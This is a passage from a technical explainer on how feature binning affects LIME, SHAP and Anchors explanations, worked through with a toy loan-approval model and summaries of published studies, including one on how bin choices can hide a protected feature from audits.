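| 76 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

The lender's decision changes at 60, and the SHAP value changes only there. LIME's coefficient changes at 50 and 75, where the decision stays the same, but not at 60. LIME also gives B's income a positive coefficient, so a chart would show it as favouring approval, although it is the reason for the refusal.

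Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any model, LIME's explanation depends only on the bins that contain the case. They tested this on a kernel model trained on wine data by explaining one wine, then explaining new cases drawn from the same combination of bins. The explanations were indistinguishable except for sampling noise. The surrogate's prediction therefore can't match the model's output for every case in a combination of bins unless the model's output is constant there.

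An advantage of this behaviour is that if a clerk records A's income as 62.1 instead of 62, the explanation stays the same apart from sampling noise. Two applicants with nearly identical details will also usually get the same explanation, which is easier to defend to a customer than two charts that differ for no visible reason.

The stability ends at the edge of a bin, where a rise in income from 74.9 to 75.1 triples the coefficient from 0.133 to 0.4. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why other researchers had found LIME unstable. Stability inside a bin is also desirable only if the model behaves consistently there, and the loan model does not behave consistently between 50 and 75.

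### How a feature can disappear

Binning can also hide a feature that has a strong, steady effect on the output. Take the model f(x) = kx, where x is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and k is any number. With four bins, the mean values of x in the bins are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A case with x = 0.1 falls in the third bin. The average for the other three bins is −0.83, so LIME's coefficient is k × (2.5 + 0.83) = 3.33k.

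With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same case now falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0. The average of the other four means is also 0, so the coefficient is zero.

| x | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3.33k | 0 | −0.1k |
| 0.1 | 3.33k | 0 | 0.1k |
| 1.9 | 3.33k | 0 | 1.9k |
| 4.9 | 3.33k | 5k | 4.9k |

The SHAP value is kx for every x, because the average of x is zero. With four bins, LIME gives x = 0.1 the same coefficient as x = 4.9 and the opposite coefficient to x = −0.1, even though 0.1 and −0.1 are almost the same.

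The zero in the five-bin column does not depend on k, so a feature could have by far the largest effect in the model and still get a zero in the explanation. Changing the bandwidth would not help, because the bandwidth does not affect the coefficients of a linear model.

Garreau and von Luxburg found the same cancellation when they ran LIME itself. They used a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained one case near the centre of the data. They ran LIME 100 times, with 5,000 perturbed samples per run and the default bandwidth. Moving from four bins to five brought all ten of LIME's coefficients close to zero, as their formula predicted. They argue that changing the number of bins should not erase a meaningful feature.

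Whether LIME's zero is an error depends on how someone reads it. At x = 0.1, the zero describes how far x moves this output from the average more accurately than LIME's 3.33k does. SHAP's value is also close to zero there, because the case is so close to the average. At x = 1.9, the zero is less accurate than the 3.33k. At either value, a reader who took the zero to mean that the model ignores x would be wrong.

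Cancellation can also happen with an even number of bins. Suppose the samples in four income bins have average incomes of 10, 20, 40 and 90. The mean of the first, second and fourth averages is 40, the same as the third bin's average, so a linear model's income coefficient would be zero for everyone in the third bin. Real incomes are often skewed in roughly this way, with a few very high values in the top bin.

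### Why decision trees produce artefacts

A decision tree divides the cases into boxes and gives every case in a box the same output. Garreau and von Luxburg first cut these boxes along LIME's bin edges, so that each piece lies inside a single combination of bins. The tree is then a sum of functions, one for each piece. LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, so they could work out each piece's contribution separately.

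Let I be the share of the samples in that combination that fall inside the piece. With d features, p bins per feature and a very large bandwidth, a piece with an output of 1 adds the following to a feature's coefficient:

- I / pᵈ⁻¹ if the case and the piece are in the same bin on that feature
- −I / ((p − 1)pᵈ⁻¹) if they are in different bins

The loan model is a small tree with one box of approvals, which the quartile edges cut into four pieces. For A, they contribute:

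| Income and debt of the piece | I | Added to the income coefficient | Added to the debt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| income 60–75, debt 0–25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| income 60–75, debt 25–50 | 0.6 | 0.150 | −0.050 |
| income 75–100, debt 0–25 | 1 | −0.083 | 0.250 |
| income 75–100, debt 25–50 | 1 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| Total | | 0.133 | 0.267 |

The approvals of people with incomes above 75 lower A's income coefficient by a total of 0.167. These approvals count against A's income because the people are in a different income bin, even though the approvals show that A could earn more without losing the loan. People who earn more than 75 and share A's debt bin make the largest contribution to A's debt coefficient.

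Even with a narrower bandwidth, a piece at the other end of the data can strongly influence the explanation if it shares the case's bin on one feature, because the weights depend only on whether the bins match, not on how far apart the values are. This is how low debt got a positive coefficient for the applicant with an income of 20.

Garreau and von Luxburg mapped the effect for a model that returns 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere by running LIME at the centre of every combination of bins. The coefficients were small in most places far from the rectangle, where the model's output is constant. But they could be large at any distance in the row and column of bins that line up with the rectangle.

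Narrower bins do not remove the artefact, which also appeared when the researchers replaced the rectangle with a smooth bump and used ten bins per feature. It can also affect random forests. A forest averages many trees, so its explanation averages their artefacts too. Some may cancel out, but the method does not ensure this.

### Anchors with quartile edges

Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a borderline case in their survey of attribution methods because it produces a rule instead of coefficients. The least-squares equations and the cancellations do not apply to it. But the conditions in its rules can only use bin edges, which Alibi places at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles by default, according to Seldon's *anchor tabular*.

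A and B then have the same six conditions available: income above 25, income above 50, income at most 75, and debt at most 25, 50 or 75. The most precise rules that the search could build from them are:

| Applicant | Rule | Prediction | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income above 50 and debt at most 50 | approve | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| B | income at most 75 | refuse | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A fifth of the people covered by A's rule have incomes between 50 and 60, and the lender refuses them. Adding "income at most 75" would reduce the rule's precision to 0.6, because it would remove people whom the lender approves. A fifth of the people covered by B's rule have incomes between 60 and 75. The lender approves the half of them with debt below 50, so the rule wrongly predicts refusal for 10% of the people it covers.

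Neither rule reaches the usual threshold of 0.95. More samples or a wider beam would not help, because no better rule exists with these bin edges. The rules also fail to separate the applicants, because B satisfies the rule for approval and A satisfies the rule for refusal.

A user could lower the threshold to 0.8 so that A's rule passes. A would then see an income limit of 50 thousand and a margin of 12 thousand, when the real margin is 2 thousand. The reader can at least tell from the printed precision that the rule has many exceptions. With a LIME bar chart, the user would have to look up the surrogate's prediction or its R² to get a similar warning.

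Even when a rule passes, its thresholds are bin edges, which may not be the model's limits. The Alan Turing Institute warns that binning can create arbitrary thresholds. If the debt condition is correct, any income edge between 57.9 and 62 gives A a rule with a precision of at least 0.95, as does any edge between 55 and 66.7 for B. The lender could therefore tell A that an income above 58 was enough and B that an income of 66 or less was too low, and both rules would count as valid anchors.

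Anchors still needs ranges, because a rule built on exact values would cover almost nobody else. But quartile edges depend only on how the data are distributed, not on the model's outputs. The debt limit in A's rule is right only because the median debt happens to be 50.

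## Choosing bins, or explaining without them

LIME and Anchors went wrong on A and B mainly because their default bin edges fall at 50 and 75, and a user can change those edges. But someone can also bin a feature earlier, when preparing the data. SHAP then explains the binned feature, although it does no binning itself.

### Bins that arrive with the data

If an analyst replaces every income with the midpoint of its quartile bin before running SHAP, the only incomes left are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. A and B both become 62.5, which is above the lender's limit of 60, so B's refusal turns into an approval. Half of all applicants now meet the income condition instead of 40%, and the average output rises from 0.2 to 0.25. For either applicant, v(income) and v(debt) are both 0.5 and v(both) is 1, so SHAP gives 0.375 to income and 0.375 to debt. These values are calculated correctly, but for B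 they explain an approval, when the model refused B on the original income.

Other numbers of equal-width bins give other results:

| Income bins | Income used for A | Income used for B | SHAP values for A (income, debt) | SHAP values for B (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62 | 55 | 0.45, 0.35 | −0.30, 0.10 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | −0.25, 0.08 | −0.25, 0.08 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.375 |
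| 5 | 70 | 50 | 0.45, 0.35 | −0.30, 0.10 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 56.25 | −0.28, 0.09 | −0.28, 0.09 |

Five bins reproduce the original values exactly because one of the edges is 60. Eight bins are finer, but they turn A's approval into a refusal.

Comparing decisions before and after binning shows little of how much the explanations change. With four bins, the decision changes only for the 5% of applicants with an income between 50 and 60 and debt below 50. The SHAP values change for everyone, because more of the background data now meets the income condition. An applicant who fails both the income and debt conditions gets −0.125 for each feature instead of −0.10.

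An explanation that uses bins can be faithful if the model itself learned from binned data. Suppose the lender trained a new model on quartile bins and past decisions. Of the past applicants who shared both of A's bins, 60% got a loan, so a model that learned this rate would return 0.6 for both A and B. SHAP would give each of them 0.15 for income and 0.25 for debt. This explanation would be faithful because the new model treats the two alike. The explanation should therefore use the same values as the model.

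### How far binning can move a SHAP value

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied both situations with US census data from Virginia. One boosted-tree model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using data on 46,144 people. Another predicted whether a person had public health insurance, using data on 25,524 people.

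In the first set of experiments, they binned age and retrained the income model each time. Age moved by up to 20 positions in the SHAP ranking, and it often dropped three to five positions when it had been the most important feature. The income data have only eight features, so age could move 20 positions only if the ranking counts each category of a feature such as occupation separately. Age generally became more important as the number of bins grew, because the model had more detailed information about age.

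In the second set, they kept the model fixed and changed only the values given to the explainer. For one person, replacing exact age with 12 equal-width bins moved age from first place to fifth. They illustrate the reason with Ann, a 30-year-old loan applicant in a dataset where most people are somewhat older. Being exactly 30 is unusual in that dataset, but being below 50 isn't. SHAP compares her with the background data, and once age is binned, a comparison with someone in the same bin attributes nothing to age.

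A lender could exploit this to hide its use of a protected feature. Hwang and colleagues simulated such a lender with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. Over 300 attempts, the search adjusted the bin edges to push age down the ranking while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal-width bins. Fidelity was the share of people whose SHAP values still added up to the class the model had originally predicted. In the income data, it ranged from 88.6% with two bins to about 94.6% with seven, and in the insurance data from 94.4% to 97.4%. By this measure, the quartile midpoints in the loan example would score 95%, although they changed everyone's explanation.

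Age generally ranked lower with the attack's bins than with equal-width bins, but the attack's advantage over exact ages shrank as the number of bins grew. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimising many bin edges at once. Merging White and Black people into one category in the insurance data also reduced the importance of race to nearly zero, while fidelity was still 98%.

The paper gives two different accounts of the attack. In its description of the experiments, the model was trained on exact ages and stayed fixed, but in its formal definition, the model is trained on the binned feature. The difference matters because the attack shows that the lender can change the explanation without changing its decisions only if the model stays fixed.

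The paper offers no technical defence but recommends that audits cover data preparation. In its scenario, the auditor receives the model and the prepared data but not the original records. An auditor who also had those records could run the model on both versions of each row. The two outputs would differ for B but agree for A, so for A the auditor would also need to compare the SHAP values.

### A comparison of SHAP and LIME on binned ages

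Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how binning affects SHAP and LIME on the same people, which matters to an analyst choosing between the two methods for uncertain data. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using the exact ages and eleven other features of 32,561 people in the UCI Adult data, a 1994 US census extract. Without retraining the forest, Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or based on quantiles. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2.

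Patel ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 test cases under all six schemes. LIME's own binning was switched off because it would have binned age even in the comparison with exact values. KernelSHAP used 40 background rows and 1,500 sampled sets of features, and LIME used 5,000 perturbed samples. Patel also ran both methods several times on the exact ages, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the value each gave age varied.

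The first two columns of results give the median change in age's attribution as a multiple of that run-to-run variation. The last column gives the number of people whose SHAP value for age changed more than it did in 95% of the repeat runs, while their predicted class stayed the same.

| Age bins | SHAP: change relative to run-to-run variation | LIME: change relative to run-to-run variation | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
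|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's value for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation under every binning scheme, while LIME's did so only with three bins. The forest seemed almost unaffected. The predicted class changed for between one and seven of the 120 people, and the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. So a normal accuracy check would not have revealed the change in the explanations.

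The multiples make the changes look larger than they are, because KernelSHAP's run-to-run variation was very small. The largest median change, 59 times that variation, was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability, and the smallest was less than a tenth of a point. An applicant would hardly notice the smallest change, even if it was statistically clear.

Rankings barely changed either. The median correlation between the order of the features before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found moves of 20 places, which is consistent with this result because they retrained the model and reported the extremes, whereas Patel kept the model fixed, treated each categorical feature as one column and reported medians. With the coarsest bins, age itself still moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP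 and 62% under LIME. Binning might therefore affect readers who compare the sizes of two reasons for a prediction, but not those who only want the main reasons.

#### What SHAP explains after binning

Patel also shows why SHAP responds. Write q for the step that replaces age with its bin midpoint, f for the model, x for the explained case and B for the background data. To evaluate a set of features, KernelSHAP builds artificial rows that take some values from x and the rest from a row of B. The age in such a row comes from one or the other, so it makes no difference whether q is applied to the finished row or to x and B beforehand. Therefore:

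SHAP(f after q, explained at x, background B) = SHAP(f, explained at q(x), background q(B))

A numerical check on 12 cases found no difference between the two sides. In other words, SHAP gives an ordinary explanation of the unchanged model for a slightly different person, compared with a slightly different population. B's value of 0.375 for income is the correct value for a different applicant, one who earns 62.5 thousand in a population where half of the people earn more than 60 thousand.

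The identity doesn't hold for LIME. With its binning switched off, LIME still draws exact ages and fits its surrogate to them, while the outputs come from the model with binned ages. It therefore fits a straight line to a step function, which can smooth out the steps. Patel gives two other possible reasons for LIME's smaller response. LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the output, whereas with SHAP the change has to appear in some feature's value. LIME's own noise could also hide an effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but Patel proposes a test. If the straight line is responsible, the effect should appear once LIME's neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

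Where LIME's multiples are below 1, the change from binning was smaller than the noise from random seeds. A user who ran LIME once on each version, with different seeds, could not tell the effect of binning from chance. Patel kept seed noise out of the measured change by using the same seed for the exact and binned versions, so a multiple below 1 can still reflect a real effect.

The study covers one dataset, one feature and one type of model, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to others. It also measures how much the explanations change, not whether they are correct. LIME's small response is therefore no reason to prefer it for badly prepared data. If everyone under 41 is given an age of 29.2, an explanation that hardly changes could be robust, or it could be too coarse to reflect the change in the model's input.

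### Fitting bins to the model's outputs

If the model receives exact values but the explanation needs ranges, the user has to choose where the ranges begin and end. Unlike quantile bins, *supervised* bins are based on the outputs, with an edge where the outputs change.

Sokol and Flach compared the two kinds of partition on four datasets, two for classification (wines and breast tumours) and two for regression (Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes). They scored each partition by its *impurity*, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within its groups. For classes, the impurity of a group is

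Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c))

where p(c) is the share of the group that belongs to class c. It is zero if everyone in the group has the same class. For numerical outcomes, they used the average squared error instead. The score of a partition is the average over its groups, weighted by their size.

The supervised partitions came from decision trees. A tree splits the data wherever the split makes the groups purer, and each leaf is one group. The *global* variant used one tree or one set of quartile edges for the whole dataset. The *local* variant used a separate tree or set of edges for each case, based only on data whose distance from that case was within 30% of the greatest distance between any two cases.

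The trees needed far fewer groups than the quartile bins to reach a similar impurity, especially in the local variant. The table shows how many leaves a tree needed before it beat the quartile bins on the regression datasets:

| Dataset | Variant | Groups from quartile bins | Tree leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | global | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | global | 428 | 224 |
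| Diabetes | local | 245 | 112 |

The quartile bins in this table still had all their detail. LIME's same-bin indicators were less pure.

The quartile bins did little grouping on the diabetes dataset. They split its 442 patients into 428 groups, so almost every patient was alone in a group, and a group of one always has zero impurity. The tree reached the same purity with about half as many groups, but 224 leaves are still far too many to read.

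The comparison favoured the trees, because Sokol and Flach scored them on purity, which trees are built to optimise, and on the same data used to build them. They also used the true outcomes in place of a model's outputs, arguing that this would not affect the comparison. That is plausible, since a tree can be fitted to either, but they did not test the resulting explanations or whether anyone understood them. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that choosing bin edges using the outputs wastes fewer groups.

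In the loan model, the 16 combinations of quartile bins have an average impurity of 0.06, while a tree with three leaves has an impurity of zero. The leaves are income at most 60, income above 60 with debt below 50, and income above 60 with debt of 50 or more.

#### Why three bins are usually enough

Same-bin indicators depend only on the edges of the case's own bin, so Sokol and Flach recommend supervised bins, with at most three per feature. Three bins would suit a lender that approved incomes between 45 and 85. The actual loan model needs only two bins per feature, split at 60 for income and 50 for debt.

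If LIME used those two splits, its explanations would change considerably. Suppose the samples are spread like the real applicants and have equal weight. A sample with an income above 60 has a 50% chance of approval and one below has none, so the income coefficient is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Both get +0.4 for debt. B's chart would now correctly show income as the reason for the refusal.

| Terms in the surrogate | A: income, debt | B: income, debt | Surrogate's prediction for A and B | Variation explained, for A |
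|---|---|---|---|---|
| quartile bins | 0.13, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.27 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10% |
| decile bins | 0.33, 0.22 | −0.22, 0.22 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 9% |
| bins split at 60 and 50 | 0.50, 0.40 | −0.50, 0.40 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 63% |

The surrogate still predicts 0.7 rather than 1 for A because it adds the two effects, and no choice of bin edges can turn a sum into an "and".

The exception to this advice is a surrogate that could use several bins per feature, or combine chosen bins into one term, because it would benefit from finer edges. For example, "blood pressure too low or too high" is one idea made of two separate intervals. Sokol and Flach suggest allowing such combinations if they help the reader.

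#### Where to fit the edges

Edges that suit one case may not suit another, so Sokol and Flach argue for refitting them for each explanation. The size of the neighbourhood determines which limits the tree can find. With their 30% radius, A's neighbourhood extends to debts of about 64 and includes both of the lender's limits. With a radius of 20, it would stop at a debt of 42. The lender would approve everyone in it with an income above 60, so the tree would split on income alone. That tree would describe A's neighbourhood correctly, but a reader might conclude that the lender ignores debt.

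Fitting each feature separately is simpler but can miss thresholds that matter only in combination. Suppose a model approved people with income above 50 and debt below 50, and also people with income below 50 and debt above 50. It would approve half of the applicants on either side of an income of 50, so a fit to income alone would not find that threshold. A tree fitted to both features can represent the pattern, but the usual algorithms choose one split at a time and may choose a poor first split because neither feature is informative alone.

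The LIME library offers "entropy" bins as an alternative to quartiles and deciles, and lets users write their own binning method. Entropy bins need a label for each row. This label should be the model's prediction, because recorded outcomes would put the bin edges where repayment rates change instead of where the lender's decisions change. In R, the lime package can use any number of quantile or evenly spaced bins. Garreau and von Luxburg mention another R implementation, localModel, which chooses bins for each explained case.

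Alibi's Anchors gives less control, because *alibi.utils.discretizer* takes a single list of percentiles for all the numeric features. A user who wants a bin edge at a particular income has to work out its percentile first. In the loan example, the list "50, 60" would be enough for Anchors to find the exact rules for both applicants.

### Other ways to get the limits right

#### More bins

Finer quantile bins are the easiest change. In the loan data, a limit in the middle of the range can be 12.5 thousand from the nearest quartile edge but no more than 5 thousand from the nearest decile edge. For Anchors, finer bins mainly produce better rules but make the search longer.

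Decile bins have mixed effects on LIME. They separate A from B and give B's income the right sign, but the surrogate for A explains slightly less of the overall variation than it does with quartile bins. Its income indicator now covers only incomes from 60 to 70, so it groups incomes above 70, which can lead to approval, with those below 60, which cannot. About 500 of 5,000 samples fall in A's income bin, instead of 1,250, so its coefficient varies more between runs. If the lender's limit were 65, A would again share a bin with people on both sides of it.

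#### Thresholds with a meaning in the domain

Bins can use thresholds that readers already know, such as lenders' score bands or doctors' cut-offs for high blood pressure. Unlike quantile edges, these thresholds don't move when the dataset changes, so an explanation from March can be compared with one from June.

But the model may not follow familiar thresholds. If the lender's staff divide incomes at 40 and 70, an explanation that uses those thresholds will put A and B in the same group, just as quartile bins do. Sokol and Flach want bins that are both meaningful to the reader and reasonably uniform in their outputs. The second requirement is easy to test by comparing the impurity of the familiar bins with that of bins from a small tree fitted to the model. If the two are close, the familiar thresholds are the better choice. Otherwise, the tree's thresholds are better, perhaps after rounding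 59.7 to 60 and checking that this changes few predictions.

Involving the reader in choosing the concepts is harder at scale. It makes more sense for a lender that sends the same kind of explanation every day than for an analyst investigating one unusual case.

#### LIME without bins

A user can switch off LIME's binning. The surrogate then uses the feature values themselves, and its coefficients are slopes. Unlike same-bin coefficients, these slopes show whether the prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. In the loan example, with evenly spread samples of equal weight, the approval rate rises by 0.7 percentage points for each extra thousand of income and falls by 0.6 for each extra point of debt.

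Those slopes are the same for every applicant, and the surrogate predicts 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B. It has the directions right but contains no trace of a limit at 60. A narrower neighbourhood makes the slopes local, but then its width largely determines the result. Suppose the samples are spread evenly around A and all have debt below 50:

| Incomes sampled | Change in approval rate per extra thousand of income |
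|---|---|
| 61 to 63 | 0 |
| 57 to 67 | 12.6 percentage points |
| 42 to 82 | 3.7 percentage points |

The narrowest neighbourhood doesn't reach the limit, so income appears not to matter. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a proof that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. For a model that jumps from 0 to 1, that response is zero almost everywhere. LIME without bins is better suited to models whose outputs change smoothly.

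With the bins switched off, the user still has to choose how to draw the samples. The R version, lime, can draw numeric values from a distribution estimated from the data or from a normal distribution.

Comparing R² is not enough to choose between binned and unbinned LIME. In Patel's data, the median R² was 0.545 without binning and about 0.62 with it, but the higher figure does not mean a better explanation, because the two surrogates estimate different effects. The unbinned surrogate estimates the effect of an extra year of age, and the binned one estimates the effect of being in a certain age range. They also have different samples and weights, so each R² describes the fit to a different set of outputs. In the loan example, by contrast, the unbinned straight lines explain 46% of the variation and the binned quartile indicators explain 10%. B could not learn from either surrogate how much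 more income the lender requires.

R² also barely changed when the explanation did. Across Patel's six binning schemes, the median R² for unbinned LIME stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even though the coarsest bins changed LIME's value for age by three times its run-to-run variation.

#### A small tree as the surrogate

Sokol and Flach recommend using a tree fitted to the model's outputs as the surrogate itself, rather than only as a source of bins. This avoids both the merging and the sum. The three-leaf tree for the loan model returns 1 for A and 0 for B. A's path is "income above 60 and debt below 50". B's path is "income at most 60", and the neighbouring branch shows that a higher income would lead to approval if debt stayed below 50. LIME, SHAP and Anchors each gave only part of this information for B.

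Trees also have weaknesses. Each split uses a single feature, so a tree needs many small splits to approximate a limit on a combination of features, such as a loan of no more than four times income. When two first splits are almost equally good, a different random sample can produce a tree that looks quite different, even if its predictions are similar. A prediction built from many small contributions also needs a large tree, just as it needs a long anchor. A tree is a good explanation if it reproduces the outputs well with five leaves, but not if it needs fifty, because a tree that large needs explaining itself.

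Rules from trees can also go into a weighted sum. Sokol and Flach describe a method by Friedman and Popescu that fits a random forest, extracts rules from it and uses them as the yes-or-no terms of a linear model. One term, "income above 60 and debt below 50", would reproduce the loan model exactly. With a real forest, however, many rules overlap, so the weight of any one rule is hard to interpret.

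#### Rules that search for their own limits

A rule search could also work without fixed bin edges, by starting from a narrow interval around A's income and widening it as long as the rule stayed precise enough. The rule would then not depend on a bin edge happening to fall near 60.

However, the precision threshold would then determine the rule's limits, as the bin edges did before. At a threshold of 0.95, the search would stop at the loosest limits that still pass, 57.9 for A and 66.7 for B, rather than at 60. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would bring the limits to 59.6 and 61.2, but confirming them would take more samples, many of which would have to lie in the thin strip between the rule's limit and the model's. Free limits are worth having only if the threshold is high and the search concentrates its samples near the edges of the rule.

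### A procedure for choosing

The order of the steps matters, since no choice of bins in the explainer can repair data that someone binned beforehand.

1. Find out which values the model learned from. If it learned from bins, use the same bins in the explanation. If it learned from exact values, give the explainer exact values for the case and for the background data.
2. Decide whether the reader needs ranges at all. If a division of the prediction among the features is enough, use SHAP on the exact values.
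3. If the reader needs limits, fit a small decision tree to the model's outputs around the case. If a few leaves reproduce those outputs well on new samples, present the tree or the case's path through it.
4. If the explanation has to come from LIME or Anchors, take the edges from the tree, with at most three bins per feature for LIME. Replace them with familiar thresholds where the outputs are about as uniform.
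5. Move each edge slightly and run the explanation again. If a sign or a rule changes, the edge is too uncertain to present as the model's limit.
6. Report the edges, how they were chosen and which dataset they came from.

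## From single predictions to the whole model

The explanations of A and B cover only two applicants, but a global explanation has to cover all applicants. With SHAP, an analyst can explain many applicants and average the results. The terms in LIME explanations and the rules from Anchors differ from case to case, so with these methods the analyst selects a few explanations that together represent the rest.

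### The mean absolute SHAP value

The usual global summary of SHAP is the mean absolute value. If φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for case i, the importance of feature j over n cases is:

Iⱼ = (1/n) × Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

The loan model has only four possible SHAP explanations, so the average is easy to calculate:

| Income | Debt | Share of applicants | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
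| above 60 | below 50 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| at most 60 | below 50 | 30% | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| above 60 | 50 or more | 20% | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| at most 60 | 50 or more | 30% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Mean absolute value** | | | **0.24** | **0.20** |
| Signed mean | | | 0 | 0 |

The signed means are zero because SHAP measures each applicant against the average and the features are independent. The absolute values don't cancel, and their mean is slightly larger for income than for debt.

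A very different lender, one that approved incomes below 40 instead of above 60, would also get averages of 0.24 and 0.20, because the averages don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Adding a plus or minus sign to each bar would not always help, because some features have no overall direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ϕ-Table*, give the example of a model whose output depends on the square of one feature and rises steadily with another. The squared feature can have the larger mean absolute SHAP value, even though high and low values both raise the output. They suggest fitting a linear regression to the model's outputs and printing its coefficients, confidence intervals and fit beside the SHAP ranking. In their tests on seven datasets, the share of top-ranked features without a clear direction ranged from none to 36%.

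The averages also hide interactions. Suppose a model's approval probability starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 if income is above 60 and by 0.4 if debt is below 50. Its mean absolute values are again 0.24 and 0.20. In that model low debt helps everyone equally, but the actual lender ignores debt unless income is above 60.

The ranking of features in a subgroup can differ from the ranking in the whole population. Among applicants with an income above 60, debt has a mean absolute value of 0.35 and income 0.30. Among the others, debt has 0.10 and income 0.20. Debt therefore ranks first in the only group where it can change the decision, but second overall.

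### Plots of the individual values

Lundberg and colleagues proposed two plots that keep the individual values. A *summary plot* has a row for each feature, with a dot for each case. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. For the loan model, the income row would have clusters at −0.30, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.45, with all the high incomes on the right. In the debt row, the low debts would be on the right.

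A summary plot also shows effects that are large but rare. If a feature adds 0.5 to the output for 2% of cases and hardly affects the others, its mean absolute SHAP value is only about 0.02, which is easy to overlook on a bar chart. In the summary plot, those few cases lie far from the rest.

The colours show that higher incomes help, but not where the decision changes. A *dependence plot* does show this, because it puts a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the income plot, the points form flat lines that jump at 60:

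| | Income at most 60 | Income above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt below 50 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Debt 50 or more | −0.10 | 0.15 |

The points form two lines on each side of the jump because the effect of income depends on debt. The model without an interaction would have only one line on each side. Colouring the points by debt shows that the jump is three times as large for people with low debt.

B could read the limit of 60 from this plot, with a precision that depends on the number of applicants explained. With 200 applicants, the nearest incomes on either side of 60 would be about 1 thousand apart on average. If each income had been replaced with the midpoint of its quartile bin, the plot would show only that the limit lies between 37.5 and 62.5.

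### Choosing cases with submodular pick

LIME coefficients are harder to average because they can be for different income ranges. A's income coefficient is for "income between 50 and 75", while someone who earns 90 has a coefficient for "income above 75". In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed *submodular pick*, which chooses a few explained cases for a person to read.

The method first explains many cases and puts the absolute coefficients in a table, where |wᵢⱼ| is the coefficient of feature j for case i. It scores each feature by:

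Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)

It then looks for a set V of at most k cases that maximises

c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over every feature j with a nonzero coefficient in at least one case in V

Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen cases include it. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method uses a greedy search that repeatedly adds the case that increases c(V) the most. c(V) is *submodular*, meaning that a case never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Because c(V) also never falls as cases are added, the greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

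Suppose a lender uses four features and asks LIME for two per applicant:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.44 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Score Iⱼ | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

P and Q each score 2.1, R scores 1.8 and S scores 1.0. If the method picks P first, Q adds nothing, R adds 0.6 for late payments, and S adds 1.0 for late payments and years in job. The method therefore picks S second, although S has the smallest coefficients. Together, P and S cover all four features.

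Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea by asking people which of two text classifiers would work better on new documents. People who saw six explanations chosen by submodular pick identified the better classifier more often than people who saw six chosen at random.

The method works only if the explanations leave some features out. LIME's default explanations of the loan model give both features a nonzero coefficient for every applicant, so any single applicant reaches the maximum score. The analyst might then see only A's approval and no refusals. One remedy is to treat each bin as a separate column. Four applicants would then be enough to show the coefficients for all four income bins and all four debt bins.

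### Sets of anchors

Anchors starts its search from one case, but B's anchor, "income at most 60", describes how the model treats 60% of applicants. That is some global insight, although the Alan Turing Institute lists among the method's limitations that it explains only individual cases and gives none.

An analyst can extend this by collecting anchors for many cases and choosing a small set with high *joint coverage*, the share of cases that satisfy at least one rule in the set. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in the Anchors paper with another greedy search. With decile edges, three rules cover every applicant in the loan example:

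| Rule | Prediction | Own coverage | Added to joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| income at most 60 | refuse | 60% | 60% |
| debt above 50 | refuse | 50% | 20% |
| income above 60 and debt at most 50 | approve | 20% | 20% |

Together, these rules explain the whole model better than the mean absolute SHAP values do, because they contain both limits and show how the conditions combine.

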